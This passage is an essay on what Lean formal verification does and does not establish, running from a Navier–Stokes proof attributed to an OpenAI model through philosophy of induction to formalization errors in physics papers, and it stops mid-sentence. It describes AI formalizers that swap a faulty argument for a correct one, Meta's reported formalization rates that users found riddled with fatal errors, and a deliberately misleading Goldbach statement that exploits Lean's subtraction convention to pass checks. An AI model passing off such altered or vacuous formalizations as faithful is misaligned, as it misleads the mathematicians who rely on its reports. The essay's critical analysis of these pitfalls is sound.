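The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning a fluid that starts at rest or moving smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean formalization. The formalization took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

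The theorem answers the official prize question, but many experts had a different question in mind, so the Lean statement can match the official wording perfectly without answering what people wanted to know. Charles Fefferman's official text from 2000 includes a version in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's model solved that version. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists were thinking of a fluid with no external force. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can never work without a highly contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem is not.

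Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also argue, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that the formalization gives no assurance that the written proof is correct, because the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. An AI system that formalizes a proof typically keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean only checks whether the code proves the theorem, so the system can repair a mistake in the original argument or replace the argument.

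They demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof that used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean and received a valid proof, but it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not verify the written argument.

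Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that people who are unsure of a proof they have written can formalize it to see whether it fails somewhere. This test can miss an error if an AI translates the proof and fixes the error along the way. *ProofFlow* (2025) therefore aims to translate the proof faithfully as well as the theorem, using a graph of which steps depend on which.

Bastounis and colleagues found two clear mismatches in the Navier–Stokes papers. One concerns a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written lemma needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms, one for each pair k of whole numbers. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the written proof and roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in Lean. Such a sum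 is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so both arguments work at this step. The written lemma is stronger than the Lean theorem and seems to be right, but Lean has not checked it.

The other mismatch is in an estimate used in showing that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The Lean version contains a quantity that the written one does not. The written proof cites a published theorem about certain operators, but the Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about them and one extra derivative.

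Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But the Lean code does not establish that the written proof is correct, so referees still have to check it in the usual way. This matters in practice because a mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on the paper, not on Lean.

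Checked theorems that don't say what people take them to say are likely to become more common. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

### Can any system translate mathematics faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks a polynomial p from the list and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

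p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r are undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. The translator therefore has to determine whether the equation has a solution for every n.

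This is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can predict this in every case. Suppose a translator had a device that could. For any particular n, the translator could use the device to learn whether a program that searches for solutions ever stops, and therefore whether a solution exists. But the translator would have to repeat this for infinitely many values of n, and even if the first million all had solutions, the next might not. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with such a device, no algorithm can always give the right answer once k is at least 9.

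They then add more alternating conditions of the form "for every number" and "there is a number" to the definition of N, and each added alternation makes the problem harder. A translator that always responds with either a faithful translation or a justified refusal would have to solve all of these problems. Their claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem" means precisely that it is harder than any problem defined with a finite number of these alternations.

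The result applies only to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong, so it doesn't cover a system that sometimes replies that it cannot tell. Human translators face the same limit. A translator can also make the doubtful assumption explicit. Mathlib's function `Nat.find` returns the smallest number with a given property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists, so a careful translation could include the existence of N as a condition of the theorem. The argument rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often real ones make mistakes.

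In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. The declarations all passed Lean's checks, but several Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined them and reported serious problems. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the parts that were already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. The users' criticisms come from forum comments, not a systematic audit, and models have improved since then.

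### The Goldbach experiment

Some mistranslations depend on how Lean handles expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib often supplies a default. For example, it sets the logarithm of 0 to 0, according to lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi. Mathlib also sets the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers to 0.

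This default is enough to make a naive translation of the textbook passage wrong. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But if the translator defines N with Mathlib's general function for smallest elements, Lean sets N to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the algebra without a warning.

Lean has a similar convention for subtracting natural numbers. It evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses this convention to construct a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers n from 6 upwards, a faithful version would require two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. The misleading version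 instead requires p + q − n to be 0. This is the same condition in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it also holds when p + q is less than n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n. For n = 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

The proof passed all six kernel checks that the online version of Comparator ran in December 2026. The checks were correct, since the formal statement is true. Karazoupis then tested the same two primes with ordinary integers on 999,998 even numbers, and they gave the correct sum only for n = 6.

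More kernels would not have helped, because they would all have checked the same statement, and Comparator cannot compare its challenge file with Goldbach's conjecture.

Karazoupis does not present the trick as new, and an experienced Lean user would spot it in a short statement. But a line like this could go unnoticed in a project of several million lines. That can only happen in the theorem's statement or the definitions it depends on, because the kernel catches invalid reasoning everywhere else. A reader therefore has much less to check than the whole project, although the 5,600 lines for the finite simple groups are still a lot.

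### How definitions earn trust

The most direct way to validate a definition is for an expert to read it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI had formalized his research papers correctly, even though he was probably the worst student on the course. But the papers were his own, so he already knew what each statement was supposed to mean. Someone from another field would have to learn that as well as Lean.

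*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer compares each formal statement with the source and sends it back until the two agree. The system then locks the statements before it looks for proofs, so it cannot make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement. Meta's textbooks are a reason to have people check the reviewer's decisions.

People can also prove lemmas that only a correct definition would satisfy. Suppose a library defines the greatest common divisor of two natural numbers by a complicated procedure. A reader can check the definition without studying the procedure by looking for lemmas that the result divides both numbers and that every common divisor of the two divides the result. Only one natural number has both properties, so if the kernel accepts the lemmas, the procedure must be correct.

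Known special cases provide a quicker test. A definition of "prime" should include 7 and exclude 1 and 9. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that produces a different number is wrong. Putting zeros into Buzzard's misstated theorem or trying 20 in the Goldbach experiment exposes the mistake. A definition can pass such tests and still be wrong about a case that nobody tried.

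Reuse tests a definition in ways its author did not plan. If a definition is slightly wrong, someone will eventually fail to prove a theorem that should follow from it, or will prove something absurd. Reuse has tested Mathlib's basic definitions for years, and it is starting to test those in newer libraries. For example, Taylor's collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz built a library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, and teaches other mathematicians to contribute to it.

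But reuse also spreads any mistake that remains. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a theorem in Mathlib to an off-the-shelf part, because people can use the theorem without understanding its proof. People who use a theorem this way are unlikely to reread the definitions behind it.

Each test that a definition passes makes a mistake less likely but never rules one out, and a single failure can show that the definition is wrong. Even the lemmas about the greatest common divisor help only if the reader recognizes that they describe the intended concept, which no kernel can check. Scientists come to trust a theory in much the same way, by testing it where it could fail, so part of the trust in formal mathematics is already empirical.

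## Why is there no such checker for a theory about the world?

A theorem about all natural numbers and a law about all planets both cover more cases than anyone can examine. Even in mathematics, examples alone can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But mathematicians don't have to rely on examples. The proof that the square of an odd number is odd needs only a definition and some algebra, and it covers even numbers that nobody has written down. No definition settles how planets move, so people have to find out by observing some of them for a limited time.

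### Finite data and unlimited cases

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), divided the objects of human reason into relations of ideas and matters of fact. People can discover relations of ideas by thought alone, for example that three times five equals half of thirty. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow concerns a matter of fact. Its denial is hard to believe but contains no contradiction, so a program that looks only for logical errors would find none in it.

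Hume then asked what justifies inferring the future from the past. The inference needs a premise, roughly that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't establish this premise, because we can imagine the course of nature changing without contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because arguing that the premise will continue to hold since it has held so far already assumes it.

This is the problem of induction, which is different from mathematical induction, a valid method of proof. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. Paulson points out that people have better grounds for expecting the sunrise than the chicken has for expecting food, since they have a detailed theory that also predicts eclipses. But that theory also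 rests on past observations.

A Lean user could declare as an axiom that nature is uniform and derive predictions from it. The kernel would check the derivations but accept the axiom without proof, as it does every axiom. The user would also have to specify in which respects nature is uniform. Bertrand Russell's chicken got this wrong when it expected the man who had fed it every day to keep feeding it.

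### What a failed prediction proves

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed that science can do without proofs of its laws, because one observation can refute a law that no number of observations could prove. Lean can check the logic of refutation. Let L be a law and P a prediction that follows from it:

```
theorem refute (L P : Prop) : (L → P) → ¬P → ¬L :=
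  fun h hn hl => hn (h hl)
```

The symbol `¬` means "not", and Lean treats a proof of ¬P as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of `False`. Here `h` is a proof that the law implies the prediction, `hn` is a proof that the prediction is false, and `hl` is a supposed proof of the law. `h hl` proves the prediction, and `hn` turns that proof into a proof of `False`, so the law is false.

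A successful prediction can't prove a law, because that would require a term that proves (L → P) → P → L for every law L and prediction P. No such term exists, since both premises hold and the conclusion fails when L is false and P is true. Logicians call inferring L from these premises affirming the consequent.

Lean can check that the refutation follows from `hn`, but it has to assume `hn` itself. That assumption comes from an astronomer who looks through a telescope and reports that the planet is not where the theory predicts. Popper recognized that scientists accept such reports by agreement and can reconsider any of them.

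A law also rarely implies a prediction by itself. To predict Uranus's position tonight from Newton's law of gravitation, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the other bodies and some assumptions about the telescope. Pierre Duhem concluded in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists can only test a whole group of hypotheses together. If A stands for the auxiliary assumptions, the prediction follows from L ∧ A. When the prediction fails, `refute` yields only ¬(L ∧ A), which means that the law or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, but logic does not determine which.

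One of Duhem's examples was Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory, which treated light as a stream of particles, implied the opposite. Many physicists thought Foucault had shown that light does not consist of particles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the set of assumptions behind the prediction as a whole, not any particular one. Duhem's caution was reasonable, because physicists now describe light in terms of particles, though not ones that behave as Newton supposed.

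W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. He thought even logic could be revised, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the rule that every proposition is either true or false. Logicians and physicists usually use the term "Duhem–Quine problem" for the more modest claim that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong.

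### Uranus and Mercury

Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's future positions in 1821, and the planet soon departed from them. By the 1840s the error exceeded one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. Either Newton's law was wrong or an unknown body was pulling on Uranus. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law held exactly at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed the law held and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

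Even this success did not prove everything that went into the prediction. Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune was wrong, although it put the planet in nearly the right part of the sky in 1846. He had calculated that Neptune's average distance from the Sun was about 36 times the Earth's, but it is about 30 times.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, partly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that this point moved 38 arcseconds a century further than Newton's law predicted, and Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43. Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked for Uranus and proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, said he had seen a small planet cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades but never confirmed it.

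The law turned out to be at fault. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that, in his general theory of relativity, a planet's closest point advances during each orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the length of its orbit) and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no free quantity to adjust to make the answer fit.

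No program could have told the two cases apart from the data available in 1860. For each planet, it would have had a table of observed positions, Newton's law, a list of known bodies and a mismatch. A rule to look for a missing body would have worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury, and a rule to replace the law would have failed for Uranus. A subtler program could have estimated how plausible the missing matter was, but astronomers did that too, and as late as 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the mismatch in Mercury's motion to dust near the Sun. Galle settled the Uranus case by finding the missing planet with a telescope. Settling the Mercury case took a theory that nobody had yet thought of and further tests of it, such as measurements of how the Sun bends starlight.

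Several laws can also fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would move as observed if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. More data can eliminate particular rivals. Hall's exponent would also have turned the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's work on the Moon soon ruled that out. But however many measurements there are, more than one curve fits them. If a curve f(x) passes through measurements at x₁, …, xₙ, so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ) for any number c.

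### Proofs about machines and models of nature

James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, even a computer, which engineers build to follow rules. He was replying to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote that programmers can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer said this confuses an algorithm with a program running on a machine. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a causal process. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

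The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that nobody in their field was offering an absolute guarantee. Charlie Martin, who argued with Fetzer on Usenet in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), found textbooks and papers from years earlier that listed faulty hardware and compilers among the reasons a proved program could misbehave. Fetzer quoted J Strother Moore, a leading researcher in verification, who had claimed that if the gates behave as formally modelled, the system behaves as specified. Everyone in the exchange accepted that no proof establishes that the gates behave as modelled.

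Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, called the underlying mistake the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Theorems are about the model, and people can apply them to the machine if the two match closely enough. The usual evidence for a match is that the model's predictions have succeeded. Barwise saw no reason to despair, since this is true of all applied mathematics, and models of computers are better than most because people know how the machines work.

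Practice supports Barwise's view. Gerwin Klein told Paulson how his colleagues test seL4, an operating system core whose functions have all been proved correct. They still test the assumptions behind the proofs, the speed of the code, and whether the specification describes what users wanted. Researchers testing CompCert, a partly verified compiler, found bugs in the parts without proofs. Fetzer was right that proofs cannot replace testing, but proofs can remove most of the errors that testing would otherwise find.

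The gap is much wider for natural systems, which nobody designed. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of such a system. By verification they mean showing that the model is true, which is far more than the logical check a kernel performs. One of their reasons is that natural systems are never closed. Groundwater, for example, flows through rock that nobody has drilled, and its future flow depends on rain that has not yet fallen. A hydrologist therefore cannot list everything that affects an aquifer in the way that Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

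They also argue that different models can give the same results, and that inferring a model's truth from its successful predictions affirms the consequent. Agreement with observation can therefore confirm a model only partially. That follows from the logic, but their further conclusion that models are valuable mainly as aids to thinking does not, because partial confirmation can be strong enough to act on. Newton's laws are false in detail, but they were accurate enough to land people on the Moon.

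### Is the contrast overstated?

A kernel is itself a program running on a physical machine, so Fetzer's argument applies to it as well. Strictly speaking, "Lean accepted this proof" reports an observation. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make this objection to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in *The Industrialization of Noise*, citing a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into a program whose source code looks clean. In their view, formal checking still requires trust, but layers of software now hide that need. However, their list of what a mathematician must trust wrongly includes the AI model that wrote the proof, since the kernel's result does not depend on where a proof came from.

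Mathematicians also trust one another. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe a proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to referees. If they find it convincing, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and the theorem gradually becomes established. This process can miss errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, that four colours are enough for any map, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Successful applications also build trust. Engineers trust the equations for stress partly because they see bridges stay up. On this account, people come to believe theorems much as they come to believe laws of nature.

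That is a good description of how mathematicians accept ordinary proofs. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that formal verification would fail because nobody would read the long, tedious proofs it produces. They wrote that an automatic verifier for real programs would never print "VERIFIED". The proofs about seL4 refute this prediction, which failed because it assumed that people must read a proof before they can be confident that it is correct. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) describes the purpose of formal systems as separating a statement's validity from people's understanding of it.

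DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three critics, have not changed their minds. They object that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys only whether it has been verified, and none of the ideas that make a proof useful. This is a serious complaint about the purpose of mathematics, but the verification result is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to believe a theorem.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". By a standard he takes from Descartes, he knows a result is true only once he has studied it and convinced himself. His example is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't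 be one, and a certificate from Lean does not provide that experience.

Friedman is right that a reader who sees only an announcement that Lean accepted a proof is relying on authority, but the same reader relies on authority for most ordinary mathematics too. With a Lean proof, it is easier to stop, because anyone with the exported proof and a suitable computer can run the check without the years of training needed to follow the argument. Running it would not give Friedman the understanding he wants, but he would no longer be taking anyone's word for the result.

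These objections show that nobody can accept a theorem without trusting something. But further checking reduces what we have to take on trust much more for a theorem than for a law of nature.

With a Lean proof, the remaining doubts concern a finite, unchanging file that anyone can recheck with other kernels on other computers. People still have to read the statement. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured this reading for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people had to examine to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. An expert can finish reading 55.6 kilobytes, but the reading did require experts because the statements contained 218 definitions written specially for them. Four weeks later, people still disagreed about whether one of the ten results meant what OpenAI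 said it did.

Trusting a computer to check a proof still relies on induction, because we have to assume that the computer will go on working as computers have before. But this assumption is the same for every theorem, and people test it constantly on billions of machines. Each new theory about the world, by contrast, requires trust in a new general claim.

Repeating an experiment can remove doubts about the instrument and the person who used it. Testing a law under new conditions can reveal errors that earlier tests missed. Statistical tests can limit how often scientists draw a wrong conclusion, provided that their assumptions about the data hold. But a law always covers an unlimited number of cases that scientists haven't examined, and as Krippendorf and colleagues note, failing to find a counterexample does not establish that a law always holds. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's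 remark that with any empirical law "one does not know its limitations". Newton's law had passed a century and a half of tests when it led Galle to Neptune, but it was already slightly wrong about Mercury, and rechecking the Neptune calculation could not have revealed that error.

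## What does a machine-checked derivation add to a physical theory?

No proof can establish a law of nature, but physicists spend much of their time working out what a law implies, and a kernel can check that part of the work. Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions about a formal derivation in physics:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement express the intended physics?
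3. Do the assumptions fit the system under study?

Lean can answer only the first. The other two are matters of validation.

### A theorem about kinetic energy

Their theorem that kinetic energy is never negative looks like this in Lean, with shorter names:

```
structure Body where
  m : ℝ
  v : ℝ
  pos : 0 < m

noncomputable def energy (b : Body) : ℝ := b.m * b.v ^ 2 / 2

theorem energy_nonneg (b : Body) : 0 ≤ energy b := by
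  unfold energy
  have h := b.pos
  positivity
```

To construct a `Body`, one must supply `pos`, the proof that its mass is positive. `noncomputable` only means that Lean need not turn the definition into a runnable program. In the proof, `unfold` replaces the name `energy` with its formula, `have` retrieves the proof that the mass is positive, and `positivity` proves that the energy cannot be negative, since it is a positive number times a square. Without `pos` the theorem would be false, because a mass of −2 and a velocity of 1 would give an energy of −1.

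Suppose the author forgets to divide by 2. The theorem is still true and the same proof still works, so passing the kernel's check is no evidence that the formula is right. Another lemma could expose the mistake. A constant force that pushes a body from rest should give it energy equal to force times distance, but the faulty formula gives twice that.

Even the right formula fails for bodies moving near the speed of light. The theorem remains correct, but it applies only to bodies whose kinetic energy is ½mv², which excludes fast electrons.

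Lean's default values can also distort the physics. Lean sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative does not exist. In the standard mathematical model of Brownian motion, a pollen grain's path has no derivative at any time, so Lean would assign the grain a velocity of 0 even though it is moving. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, encountered this problem when they tried to define a constant function as one whose derivative is zero, so they added the condition that the motion is differentiable.

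### Hypotheses, not axioms

A physicist can state an assumption in Lean either as a hypothesis of a particular theorem or as a global axiom. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against axioms. Suppose one file leaves energy undefined and declares as an axiom that it equals ½mv², while another declares that it follows Einstein's formula. Either file may be useful alone, but anyone who imports both can prove that two different numbers are equal, and from that can prove any statement.

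One library can contain both formulas if they are stated as hypotheses. One theorem begins "if energy is ½mv²" and another "if energy follows Einstein's formula", and readers apply whichever suits their system. Readers can also see in each theorem's statement which formula it assumes.

The hypotheses of a single theorem can still contradict one another. The theorem is then true but useless, because no system satisfies all of them. To rule this out, someone has to give an example of a system that satisfies them. For `Body`, a mass of 1 and a velocity of 0 are enough.

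### An error in a theorem about the Higgs field

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex values at each point in space and time. A popular extension has two doublets, and its potential V gives an energy for each combination of their values. Physicists need V to be stable, meaning it never falls below some fixed number, because otherwise the fields could keep dropping to lower energies.

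In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a widely cited stability condition for the two Higgs doublet model. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) tried to add the condition to a library as a routine exercise and found that it was wrong.

The argument describes the field values by an overall size K and a direction k, which is a vector of length at most 1. When K is greater than 0, the potential is

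V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. The 2006 condition is that in every direction either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This looks sufficient, because V then has a floor in each direction. If J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, for example, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄).

But stability requires a single lower bound that holds in all directions. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only in the direction (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is also zero, so the potential meets the condition. V has a minimum in each direction, but in the direction k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) that minimum falls without limit as t shrinks towards zero. It is about −100 at t = 0.1, −10,000 at t = 0.01 and −1,000,000 at t = 0.001.

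The corrected condition is that J₄ is never negative and that a single number c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. The minimum in every direction is then at least −c.

The error has little practical effect. Every stable potential meets the 2006 condition, and the condition is wrong only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists also consider only the K² term, and the error does not affect their results. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first non-trivial error that formalization has revealed in a physics paper, and he worries that many other papers contain similar ones. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but he had picked this paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize.

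He used little AI, so people wrote and checked the Lean statements. The result has no bearing on whether a second Higgs doublet exists, which is a question for experiments.

### Infinities in Stein's lemma

Suppose a laboratory receives many copies of a quantum state and has to decide whether they are the state it ordered. If it tolerates a fixed small chance of rejecting the right state, its chance of accepting a wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of copies, at a rate given by the quantum Stein's lemma. A generalized version, proposed in 2010, allows a much wider range of wrong states, including ones in which the copies are correlated.

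By 2023, physicists had found a gap in the 2010 proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma through ordinary reading. The lemma then lacked a proof until Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki published one in 2024. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) translates the new proof into Lean and reports smaller mistakes in it.

Two steps in the lemma's proof needed correction, though the lemma still holds. The first subtracts two relative entropies, which measure how easily a test can tell two states apart. Relative entropy can be infinite, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined, so the Lean proof uses only sums. The second step repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor until it is as small as required. This fails if the gap starts out infinite, so the formalizers first had to prove that a finite starting point exists,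 which was easy.

Meiburg and colleagues caught the first slip because of how they defined relative entropy. Mathlib's usual convention would have replaced an infinite relative entropy with 0. The subtraction would then have been legitimate, and they write that they could not have caught the error. A kernel can only detect a mistake if the definitions make the faulty step invalid. The proof was also incomplete when they published it in October 2025, because it still assumed a few standard facts, including the data processing inequality.

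### Gas on a surface

Adsorption is the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface. In Irving Langmuir's model of 1918, molecules land on empty sites at a rate k₁PS and leave occupied ones at a rate k₂A, where P is the pressure and S and A are the concentrations of empty and occupied sites. At equilibrium the rates are equal, and a little algebra gives the occupied fraction:

A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP), with K = k₁/k₂

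When Bobbin and colleagues formalized this derivation, they had to add conditions that certain quantities are not zero, because the algebra divides by them. Nobody would dispute these conditions. Their submitted manuscript also had a typing error in the written derivation, which they and the referees missed and a reader of the preprint found. Bobbin and colleagues remark that Lean catches such errors at once, but it does so only in Lean code, and this error was in the accompanying text.

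The theory of Brunauer, Emmett and Teller (BET), published in 1938, allows molecules to pile up on a surface in any number of layers. Laboratories use it to estimate the surface area of porous materials. The area covered by the i-th layer is proportional to xⁱ, where x is proportional to the pressure, and the derivation adds up infinitely many layers. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sums require x to be between 0 and 1, a condition missing from the 1938 derivation. At x = 2, for example, the formula x/(1 − x) for the sum x + x² + x³ + … gives −2, although the terms grow without limit. In practice x is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses, so users normally stay in the valid range.

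Bobbin and colleagues found a weak step in the 1938 paper's argument that the condensation pressure corresponds to x = 1. The paper argues that the adsorbed volume becomes infinite at both, so the two must coincide. But if the theory's constant C is less than 1, the formula also becomes infinite at a second positive pressure, where x = 1/(1 − C). That pressure lies outside the range where the sums converge, so the argument can probably be repaired, but they chose to assume that the two coincide.

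They declared the theory's other constants globally and assumed that some of them are positive. This assumption cannot cause a contradiction, because positive numbers exist. But the constants depend on the gas and the temperature, so nobody can apply a theorem about one global constant to both nitrogen and argon. Packaging the constants in a structure, as `Body` does for mass and velocity, removes this restriction.

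When one of the team described the proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". BET theory assumes, for example, that all sites on the surface are alike, which is only roughly true of many materials. Its users must also choose which pressures to fit. In a study that Ugwuanyi and colleagues cite, 61 laboratories analysed the same data, and for some materials the largest reported area was more than five times the smallest.

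A program called BETSI replaced this choice with a fixed rule. Ugwuanyi and colleagues wrote a version in Lean and proved that it follows the rule. It agreed with BETSI to machine precision on 18 of 19 data sets and differed by 0.03% on the other. Laboratories that use it should get the same area from the same data, but the proof does not show that this is the material's real surface area. The proof applies to exact real numbers, whereas the program rounds as it runs.

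### Physlib

Results like these are more useful if later work can build on them. In February 2026 Tooby-Smith (2026) announced on the Lean community's forum that his library PhysLean would merge with the quantum library that Meiburg ran. The result, Physlib, is meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. It has three parts with different standards of review:

| Part | Review |
|---|---|
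| Core library | maintainers review contributions closely for readability, reuse and fit |
| PhyslibAlpha | automated checks and a light "one-look" review, with no promise to repair code that later breaks |
| QuantumInfo | its own conventions and review norms, which the maintainers are bringing closer to the core library's |

PhyslibAlpha exists mainly for large contributions, including those written by AI. Its reviewers check that the material is mainstream physics, looks reasonable, adds no axioms, and is in the right place. The first check is necessary because a kernel accepts valid deductions from a crackpot theory just as it accepts them from Maxwell's equations.

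AI writes Lean code faster than people can review it, and Krippendorf and colleagues consider it debatable whether anyone can trust results whose definitions no human has checked. But AI is also good at writing small lemmas that would fail if a definition were wrong. Tooby-Smith, a co-author, started PhysLean, so the group has a stake in the shared libraries they favor, though these particular points count against much of the code that AI produces.

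Physlib has no single set of axioms for physics. Contributors start from whatever equations suit the problem and prove what follows. Others can later connect these starting points by deriving one theory from another.

### From particles to fluids

Hilbert's sixth problem, which he presented in 1900, was to axiomatize physics as mathematicians had axiomatized geometry. He later singled out the task of deriving the equations of fluids from the behavior of atoms. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) completes a version of this derivation with an ordinary written proof.

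They start with N hard spheres of diameter ε in a box whose opposite sides connect, so that a sphere leaving on the right returns on the left. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off one another according to Newton's laws. The derivation then takes two limits:

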